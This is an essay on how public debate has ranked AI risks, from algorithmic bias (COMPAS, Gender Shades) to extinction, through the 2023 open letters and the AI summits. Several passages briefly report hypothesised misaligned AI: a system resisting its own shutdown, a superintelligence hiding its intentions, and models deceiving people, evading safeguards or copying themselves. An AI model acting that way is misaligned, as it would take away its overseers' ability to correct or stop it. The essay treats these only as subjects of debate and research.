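# Which AI risks count as legitimate public concerns, and how that range has changed

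## What makes an AI risk a legitimate public concern?

People publicly raise risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranging from loan software that treats applicants unfairly to machines that wipe out humanity. Journalists, legislators and researchers take some of these risks seriously, argue about others and ignore or mock the rest. The range of legitimate concerns is the set of AI risks that a speaker can raise in public and expect others to debate rather than dismiss. Legitimacy in this sense is about how people treat a claim, not whether it is true, so the range can include unlikely risks and leave out likely ones.

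The dispute is mainly about two kinds of concern. Present harms are damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), job loss and surveillance. For example, a bank might train a program on its past loans, and the program might then refuse applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another because the bank's staff had done so for years. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the scenario that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe, a power-seeking AI seizes control of critical infrastructure, or of humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explained why people might be unable to switch such a system off. A shutdown might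 be politically impossible if a country relied on the system to distribute food, and the system might also act to prevent its own shutdown.

Each family has its own research and advocacy community. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and present harms, while AI safety centres on controlling advanced AI and preventing catastrophe. People outside both communities have also joined the public dispute. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark among the prominent voices on catastrophe. Among the critics it lists the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, but also Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, which builds the technology. One of the critics' charges, known as the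 distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction distracts from current problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this claim as still open where institutions are concerned.

The two families of risk are less distinct than the dispute suggests. Critch and Krueger judged in 2020 that the AI then in use was too limited to threaten human existence, but they expected some of its problems to carry over to more powerful systems. A technique that stops a self-driving car from killing a pedestrian might help keep a much stronger system safe, or it might give that system's makers false confidence and then fail. Unfairness and lack of accountability often pose no direct physical danger today. In Critch and Krueger's view, they could threaten human survival if AI came to have far greater effects across the world, much as badly governed human institutions can endanger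 the public now.

### Spheres and windows

Long before AI became news, Daniel Hallin divided views into three spheres according to how journalists treat them. He drew the spheres as a doughnut in *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book on American coverage of the Vietnam War, and the press critic Jay Rosen later explained the model in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The hole is the sphere of consensus, which contains whatever everyone supposedly agrees on. Journalists feel no duty to present opposing views or stay neutral there. The doughnut itself is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and here reporters prize balance. Everything outside the doughnut is the sphere of deviance, for people and views that journalists and the political mainstream reject as "unworthy of being heard". Journalists keep these views out of the news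 or present them as radical or impossible.

Reporters can treat the same warning about AI as legitimate controversy, deviance or consensus. A reporter who quotes a prediction of extinction and then an expert who disputes it treats the prediction as legitimate controversy. A reporter who presents it as the curious belief of a Californian subculture treats it as deviance, and one who writes about how to prevent extinction, without asking anybody whether the danger exists, treats it as consensus.

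Views move between the spheres, mostly without anyone announcing it. A presidential candidate can make an issue respectable just by talking about it. Rosen complained that journalists place views by habit and seldom notice it, so the people they exclude have nobody to argue with. He thought the internet had weakened journalists' control, since people whom the press ignored could now find one another. Hallin, in a reply that PressThink reported, agreed that the mass media had become less central since the Vietnam years but doubted that online opinion came any closer to what the public thinks. A claim about AI may therefore be in several spheres at once, as when extinction risk is treated as consensus on one forum, deviance on another and controversy in a national newspaper.

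The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that politicians can support without risking a backlash from voters. Joseph Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to potential donors how an organisation that doesn't run in elections can still influence what governments do. According to the think tank's own account, *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line from the least government interference to the most. The window covers one stretch of that line, and it can move. Americans were lenient about drink-driving until campaigners, led by a woman whose daughter had died, spent decades pressing for stricter laws. A politician who proposed relaxing those laws now would be very unpopular. For AI, the line might run from no special rules, through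 voluntary promises by companies and compulsory testing, to a halt on building stronger systems.

Hallin's spheres describe how journalists treat views, while the Overton window describes which policies politicians can safely support. A concern can be within the sphere of legitimate controversy while its remedy is outside the window. For example, newspapers might give the case for extinction risk a full hearing in a year when no candidate dares to propose a halt to AI development. The reverse can also happen. Legislators might require companies to test AI systems to prevent fraud, and the law would also please people worried about extinction, even if no legislator had mentioned their reasons. Writers now apply the term "Overton window" to almost any change in taste, so readers can easily lose the distinction between a concern and a policy.

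The press can also shape a debate without excluding anyone from it. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, rather than on what they think about them. Framing, as Entman (1993) defined it in *Framing*, means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them prominent to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Someone in AI safety might define the problem as a loss of human control and trace it to systems whose goals nobody can check. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, treated the warnings themselves as central to the problem and compared AI companies' talk of future dangers with the doubt that cigarette makers once spread about the science of smoking. There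 are more than two frames. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study of AI news that proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks and effective accelerationism, the belief that society should speed up AI development.

A frame can exclude some options from a debate while leaving people plenty to argue about. Entman observed that before the Gulf War of 1991, American politicians argued in the news over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, but tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Without publicity, negotiation won few supporters, so politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

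### Salience, acceptability and standing

People who complain that the debate on AI has narrowed may mean that a risk gets less attention (lower salience), that fewer people think it reasonable to worry about it (lower acceptability), or that some person or group is no longer seen as entitled to speak about it (lost standing). Each complaint needs a different kind of evidence.

Salience is the easiest to measure, and the classic method dates from the American presidential campaign of 1968. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts by topic and prominence. A television story counted as major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was among the first three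 of the programme. The correlation between how much major stories emphasised each issue and how much voters did was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw warned that this did not prove that the press had set the voters' agenda, but they thought this more likely than the reverse because none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill.

Counting articles is not enough to measure whether a worry is publicly acceptable, because the count includes mockery as well as respectful coverage. A researcher could instead record whether reporters answer a claim, ridicule it or take it for granted, or could ask people whether the worry deserves a reply. Most surveys don't ask this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, who were asked how large they thought the existential risk from AI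 was, how confident they felt and how much priority it deserved. Such answers measure agreement, which is related to acceptability but distinct from it, since a person may put the chance of extinction close to zero and still think the argument is worth hearing.

The reasons people give for rejecting a concern are better evidence of whether they treat it as legitimate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues chains of reasoning about AI risk, and a few of the speakers explain where the fear of extinction comes from. One attributes it to male status anxiety, one likens it to a new religion, and two trace it to fiction and culture. Any of these explanations might be true of some worried people, but an advanced AI might still be able to kill everyone. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* addresses the argument that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct.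 It replies that superior intelligence does not decide such cases, and that less intelligent species have often driven more intelligent ones extinct. A reader who rejects the concern for this reason still treats it as legitimate.

Standing is a legal term for the right to bring a challenge before a court. *Standing* (Ferree, Gamson and colleagues, 2009) applied it to the news, where a group has standing when journalists quote its interpretation of events, directly or indirectly. A mention is not enough, so an article that describes at length the people whom a faulty program accused of benefit fraud gives them no standing if it quotes only the agency that ran the program. Researchers therefore measure standing by recording whom reporters quote and on what. *Power and Representation* (2018) examined 269 broadcast stories about American protest from 1970 to 2012 to see whether the pictures on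 screen, or the activists' gender, race and age, undermined their standing. Journalists usually defend their choice of sources by saying that they quote serious players, meaning those with enough power to affect the outcome. In coverage of AI, that rule favours the head of a large company over an applicant whom its software turned down.

Salience, acceptability and standing can move in opposite directions. When everyone comes to accept that a risk is real, reporters may find nothing left to dispute, so its salience falls just as its acceptability peaks. A burst of mocking articles about extinction raises that risk's salience but lowers its acceptability. Researchers who first measured bias in software can lose standing even as the salience and acceptability of the risk rise, if newspapers write more about the bias and treat it as an established fact but quote company engineers instead. The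 forum also matters. Swoboda and colleagues point to extensive media coverage of scepticism about existential risk, which academic journals have examined much less.

### Twice the articles, a third of the share

The same figures can support opposite conclusions about how salient a risk is. Suppose a country's newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in one month, 30 of them on bias, and 600 in a month a year later, 60 of them on bias. Suppose they also publish 20,000 articles a month on all subjects in both years.

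| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 100 | 600 |
| Articles on bias | 30 | 60 |
| Bias as a share of AI articles | 30% | 10% |
| Bias as a share of all articles | 0.15% | 0.3% |

Accurate figures can support either the view that the debate has widened or the view that other topics have crowded bias out. The number of articles on bias has doubled, as has their share of all news, but their share of AI coverage has fallen by two-thirds. Keeping pace with AI coverage would have taken 180 articles on bias.

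However, "crowding out" is a causal claim, and the table can't show whether it is true. It is true only if newspapers would have run more than 60 articles on bias without the growth in other AI coverage. They might well have if their staff of technology reporters was fixed. But perhaps the growth led editors to hire more of those reporters, some of whom covered bias, and without it the count would have stayed at 30.

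Research on other subjects gives some support both to the idea that issues compete for public attention and to the idea that one issue can draw attention to another. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu argued that the public agenda has a limited carrying capacity, so issues gain attention at one another's expense. Zhu tested a mathematical model of this on three issues and found mutual competition, but also one-way attraction between issues. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park studied four months of Twitter posts, blogs and online news after South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster of 2014. They found that as attention to one target of coverage rose, attention to another fell. Researchers would need to test case by case whether AI topics compete for attention or draw it to one another.

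The totals also don't show whom the articles quote. If 20 of the original 30 articles quoted someone from AI ethics and only 15 of the later 60 did, the share quoting that community fell from two-thirds to a quarter in a year when coverage of its subject doubled.

### When a concern deserves to drop out

It is tempting to treat every widening of the range as progress. But a concern can drop out because people have examined it and answered it. Suppose that an advocacy group accuses a hiring program of rejecting women unfairly, and that independent auditors trace the finding to a counting error which the group then acknowledges. Reporters who stop repeating the accusation have wronged nobody, provided that they would look again if the program changed. Exclusion is unfair when nobody has considered the reasons, or when the low status of the speaker did the work that a reply should have done.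 Rosen's example was the American press before the Iraq war of 2003, which in his view treated opponents of the war as deviant although a case for war is always open to debate. (One newspaper columnist who admired the essay thought that this misdescribed the coverage.)

The Noema essay suggests a way to keep an answered concern open to revision. It describes checkpoints on any path to extinction by a rogue AI that would show when the hypothetical risk was becoming more pressing. Sceptics who name such warning signs in advance tell opponents what evidence would change the sceptics' minds. Popular acceptance of a concern offers no such test. The Mackinac Center grants that falsehoods and honest mistakes can shift the Overton window as easily as facts can, and cites the belief that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, which helped build support for the war.

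Accepting too many weak claims can also narrow the range of legitimate concerns later. Critch and Krueger warned that if people raise too many fears in the name of human survival that turn out on reflection to be unreasonable, others will come to regard the whole subject of AI catastrophe as inflammatory and stop listening, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. Concerns about present harms would lose credibility the same way if a series of bias claims did not hold up when audited. Past false alarms give people a reason to discount whoever raises the next one, but they don't show that it is false, and in the fable the wolf does come. With extinction, the two sides may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm, since a catastrophe that has not happened yet may still be coming.

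Critch and Krueger listed three other ways in which discussion of AI catastrophe could go wrong. It could become politicised, so that people take their view of the risk from their party, as many Americans do on climate change. Experts may then tone down what they say, and Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Researchers might also stop sharing details of the danger for fear of helping someone to cause it. And the subject might remind people too strongly of science fiction. This last problem was already real in 2020, when they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and thought that sensational press reports had deterred some academics.

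The list is a set of conjectures by two researchers who wanted more work on existential safety, and they did not measure how often any of these things happens. They recommended watching whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling each other and the public what they honestly think, and whether public and expert opinion on the risks agree. They proposed no technical research to help with either, and suggested that social scientists might be better placed to help.

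## How did bias and extinction each enter the debate?

The first scientists to warn about thinking machines did not split into two camps. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), predicted in 1950 that automatic factories would cause worse unemployment than the Depression of the 1930s. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that people might give a machine a badly stated goal and that it might then act too fast for them to stop it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do some jobs, such as a judge's, however well they performed.

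In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine far more capable than any person could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". Over the following decades, researchers such as Marvin Minsky occasionally mentioned the danger but did not call for action. The concern drew too little attention for many people to argue about whether it was acceptable.

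### Extinction reaches the headlines

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument at book length. Humans dominate other animals because of their brains' abilities, so a machine with greater abilities might come to dominate humans. It could outmanoeuvre them whenever its goals clashed with theirs, and it might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. That year the businessman Elon Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The press repeated both remarks widely. Extinction now had public attention, but the two most famous people warning of it were not AI researchers, and many AI researchers thought the talk damaged their field.

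The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, tried to bring those researchers in. Hawking and Musk both sat on its scientific advisory board. The institute drafted an open letter, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and published it on the 12th. More than 150 people originally signed it. The letter was mild. It praised what AI might do about disease and poverty, and called for research on how to avoid "pitfalls". A twelve-page attachment listed problems to work on, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs, and ended with how people could keep control of a superintelligent system. Max Tegmark, who circulated the letter, was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was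 maligning the field.

The letter made the concern more acceptable among AI researchers. Francesca Rossi, one of the signatories, said it was important for everybody to know that researchers were thinking seriously about these matters. But signing it didn't require a belief in extinction, and three weeks later Bloomberg ran a headline saying that researchers didn't think Musk was right about AI. In April 2016 an editorial in *Nature*, one of the world's leading science journals, went further than the letter. It warned that machines which outperformed people across the board might improve themselves "beyond our control", a point that Good had seldom seen made outside science fiction.

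### Evidence from software already in use

Concern about bias in software had a respectable advocate early on but very little data to support it. In 2014 Eric Holder, then the American attorney general, warned that programs which score a defendant's risk of committing another crime might be introducing bias into the courts. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but it did not. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica then did its own study, *Machine Bias* (2016). In Broward County, Florida, its reporters obtained the scores that a program called COMPAS had given to over 7,000 people after their arrests in 2013 and 2014. The reporters then looked up which of these people faced new charges within two years.

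COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. None of its 137 questions asked about race, though some asked about things correlated with race in America, such as whether a parent had ever been in jail. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test.

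ProPublica itself found that the program made mistakes at roughly the same overall rate for both groups. But a score can be equally reliable for two groups in one sense and treat them unequally in another. In a hypothetical example, 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in a second. The program labels 500 people in the first group and 250 in the second as high risk, and 60% of those labeled in each group go on to reoffend. The company can correctly say that the label is equally reliable for both groups. A defendant can also correctly say that, among people who never reoffend, the program wrongly labels 200 of 500 (40%) in the first group but only 100 of 700 (14%) in the second.

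ProPublica's investigation drew more attention to algorithmic bias, and the dispute that followed suggests that bias was already seen as a legitimate concern. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's statistics but did not call the concern absurd, whereas people often dismissed worries about extinction that way.

In October 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They had helped to organise four workshops on AI for the White House that summer, and were struck that hospitals and courts were using AI systems although nobody had an agreed method for measuring the effects on people. They wrote that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate in recent years, and that the most discussed was a highly intelligent system that would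 rule or destroy humanity. Their article is an early and clear statement of the distraction hypothesis, and also a contemporary report that extinction was getting more public attention than the harms of existing systems. They supported that report with a reference to Bostrom's book rather than a count of articles or research projects, and they were asking funders to put more money into their own kind of work.

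They called that work social-systems analysis, which means tracing a system's effects on everyone it touches, from the first idea to regulation. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further treatment, and the program learned from those records that they were at low risk. An engineer who looked only at the program's overall accuracy would have missed the error, because finding it required knowing how the hospital worked.

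Crawford and Calo saw a promising sign in a small annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. By 2018 the subject had its own conference. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), published in the first conference's proceedings, audited three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini was at MIT, and Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft, which made one of the three programs.

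Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the two researchers built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use, and ran them through the programs in April and May 2017.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
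|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that quoted only its overall figure could have said that its product was right about nine times in ten. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but accounted for more than 60% of every program's errors. To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces, and found much the same pattern. The audit did not test face recognition, in which a program identifies a particular person, and its figures describe three products as they were in spring 2017.

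*Gender Shades* made the concern more acceptable and gave more standing to the people who made such measurements. Anyone could now check a company's claim with a test the company had not designed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended or ruled out sales of theirs to American police forces. The protests clearly affected the timing more than any research paper did, but by then the companies were treating the complaint as one they had to answer.

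### The dispute at Google

By 2020 Gebru had moved to Google, where she led a team on the ethics of AI with Margaret Mitchell (no relation to Melanie Mitchell, the critic of extinction warnings). The two wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It argued that these models string words together by probability without any grasp of what they mean, and that readers supply the meaning and credit it to the machine. It also warned that text gathered from the internet over-represents the views of dominant groups, and that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy and money.

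Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless the company met certain conditions. In December 2020 the company told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. The company's head of AI research said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct.

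The dispute weakened the critics' standing inside Google but strengthened it outside. Gebru lost her say in what the company built, and other employees could see what might happen to them if they voiced criticism. But a technical paper on language models became international news, and reporters kept asking Gebru and her co-authors for their views. In 2021, Gebru founded her own organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bias probably remained about as acceptable a concern as before, since even Google did not claim that the subject was illegitimate.

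Some academics already feared that talk of extinction was getting in the way of more immediate concerns. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and social science, held in the summer of 2020, before Gebru left Google and more than two years before ChatGPT. Interviewees named superintelligence and science fiction among the stories that dominated public talk about AI, and almost all of those who discussed superintelligence thought it belonged in fiction. Chubb and colleagues conclude that stories about superintelligence and existential risk, "while important", may distract from the pressing issues of the day. In one interviewee's view, the thought experiments in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books made catastrophe easy to talk about, but that did not make it the greatest risk.

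The fear of distraction therefore predates the famous letters of 2023. The study is weaker evidence that anyone was distracted because, by its own account, it recorded what a group of specialists believed about public stories and did not examine the stories themselves. Its questions also asked directly which narratives dominated and which were missing. Not every interviewee wanted attention moved to present harms. One found stories about lost jobs and stories about human doom equally annoying, and called both "completely untrue, broadly".

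### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Anyone could now talk to a kind of system that only specialists had argued about before. Microsoft researchers who had tested GPT-4 wrote of "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as a person. These releases drew more attention to AI and to almost every worry about it.

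The Future of Life Institute's second open letter was dated 22 March and began to circulate widely about a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, whereas the 2015 letter had asked for research. More than 2,000 people had signed by the end of the month, among them Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The letter explicitly raised the risk of losing control of civilisation, although it also mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs.

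The number of signatures is a weaker measure of belief in extinction risk than it seems. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT computer science students, interviewed or surveyed 37 signatories and reported the results in Communications of the ACM. Many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and existential risk was not their main worry. All of them thought that companies were deploying advanced AI dangerously fast, and all worried about how quickly it might replace workers. Thirty-seven volunteers cannot represent tens of thousands of signatories, but their answers show that people could sign a letter known for its warning of catastrophe because they were worried about more immediate harms.

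The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its support, but the four researchers who wrote that paper criticised the letter in a statement on 31 March (DAIR Institute, 2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking artificial images and text so that people can recognise them. But they thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these, and that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They traced the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" to longtermism, the view that people today should give great moral weight to the very distant future, and called that view a dangerous ideology. They wanted laws instead that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

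In their reply, the four challenged extinction as a legitimate concern by calling the danger imaginary, and they challenged the standing of those who raised it. They wrote that decisions about AI should not belong to technology executives or to academics who depend on their money, and listed people who should have a say instead, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems. Mitchell put the complaint about priorities more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

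The reply is also good evidence that opponents of the letter saw a shift as it happened. The four were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed the letter and by "the positive media coverage it has received", though not surprised that the Future of Life Institute had written it. *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, a news article on the reply, introduced all four as major figures in AI and ethics. Their standing had held up reasonably well, but they were now responding to an agenda that somebody else had set.

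Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for some twenty years, thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time* on 29 March, he wrote that building a superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and he wanted governments to be willing to use air strikes to destroy data centres that violated it. A mainstream magazine had published the strongest version of the concern, together with a policy far outside the Overton window. The next day a reporter at the White House read out the prediction that everyone would die and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, to respond. The question drew laughter, as the concern had gained much more attention than acceptance there.

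Extinction risk gained the most standing on 1 May, when the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared a Turing Award with Bengio for the work on neural networks behind current systems, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. He said he had once thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away but now thought it might take 20 years or less. When CNN asked him about the critics who had left Google before him, he said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. Unlike Gebru, who had left after a fight over a paper on existing systems, Hinton left on good terms to warn about future ones.

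On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence of 22 words asks the world to make preventing extinction by AI a priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that day that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed. David Krueger, Andrew Critch's co-author in 2020, came up with the idea of a single sentence. The short text gave potential signatories less to disagree with than the pause letter had, and it proposed no policy.

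In a note published with the statement, the organisers explained that people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that they intended the statement to make this easier. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent, and that societies could manage several risks at once. Within days Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Two months after the laughter in her briefing room, Jean-Pierre treated a question about extinction as a fair one, though she answered only vaguely that people had to deal with the risks of AI before they could enjoy its benefits.

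The concern about extinction was far from generally accepted, and the prominence of company executives gave critics a new argument. An article in *The Atlantic* on 2 June called AI doomerism a decoy. ("Doomer" is a usually hostile slang term for someone who thinks that AI may well cause extinction.) Gebru objected that the people warning of the danger were the same people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies. *Nature*, which had raised the possibility of runaway machines in 2016, published an editorial in June 2023 that urged people to set such scenarios aside and deal with present harms. Journals seldom attack views that nobody important holds, so the editorial is evidence of how influential the concern had become as well as of resistance to it.

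### Bletchley Park

Sunak's government invited other governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government said in its introduction to the event that the summit would focus on two categories of risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to be aligned with their values and intentions.

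The first day had eight roundtables. Four were about what companies, governments and scientists should do, and the UK government's programme gave the other four to risks:

- misuse of frontier AI, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity;
- unpredictable leaps in what frontier AI can do;
- loss of human control over very advanced AI;
- the integration of frontier AI into society.

Three of the four risk sessions therefore dealt with catastrophe or with sudden advances that might lead to one. Only the session on loss of control was about AI escaping human direction. Catastrophe also included events such as a biological attack, which could kill many people without threatening humanity as a whole. Present harms were only part of the remaining session, whose subjects included elections, an example the UK government gave. The ratio fairly reflects what the hosts thought most urgent at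 this summit, but not British policy on AI in general, because their chosen subject, frontier AI, left out most of the software used in courts, banks and job centres.

A diplomatic agenda makes a subject respectable in a way that a newspaper article can't, because officials who prepare for a session on loss of control need a position on it and can no longer dismiss it as eccentric. According to the UK government's summary of the roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the discussion of loss of control touched on pausing some frontier development. Seven months earlier, the demand for a pause had seemed extreme to many people. A week after the summit, a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), again singled out misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The government controlled the guest list, which determined who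 had standing at the summit.

Present harms were still a legitimate concern at the Bletchley summit, and some of the most powerful people there insisted on discussing them. In a speech in London on the first day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an old man his health insurance was not existential for him. She was contesting the meaning of "existential", a word that those worried about extinction had made respectable. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit mentioned fairness and the reduction of bias as well as the potential for catastrophic harm.

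The University of Oxford (2023) collected reactions from its academics on 3 November. One academic, who supported the summit and thought the prime minister deserved credit for it, said "I am not a 'doomer'" before listing worries that ranged from disinformation and bias in public services to cyberattacks and easier access to biochemical weapons.

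## Which risks did governments and parties drop or take up after 2023?

The Bletchley summit became the first in a series, and each host gave the event a different name.

| Summit | Date | Main text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU |
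| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, but not the US or the UK |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China |

Governments gave safety less prominence in the titles of their AI statements over time, but they described catastrophic risks more precisely in Seoul than at Bletchley. The leaders in Seoul made safety one of three aims, as the title of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) shows. They also called for human rights, privacy and narrower digital divides between and within countries, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. In an annex, they promised to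 cooperate on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not on the list of countries in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers described loss of control in some detail, including systems that might deceive people, get round safeguards or copy themselves without permission.

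The larger change came at the Paris summit, where the French and Indian governments, as co-chairs, put inclusion and sustainability at the front of the statement. Its signatories promised to reduce inequalities and help developing countries build their own expertise. The statement covered only civil uses of AI, according to a note at the top of Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its themes were much closer to AI ethics than the Bletchley agenda had been. But the American and British governments refused to sign, Business Standard (2025) reported.

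The American and British governments had different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, objected to the agendas of both AI safety and AI ethics. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and insisted that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship. The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more clarity on global governance and a fuller treatment of national security. British officials thought that the text dealt too lightly with severe dangers.

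A year later, both signed the Indian government's declaration in New Delhi. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and training among its seven themes. Another theme is secure and trusted systems. Fortune (2026) noted that the declaration is not binding and that both the US and China endorsed it. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian government's site Vikaspedia, gives a higher count of 91 endorsers. This wide support is weak evidence of agreement about risk, because governments that disagree about which dangers are real can still agree that more people should benefit from AI, especially if they promise nothing specific.

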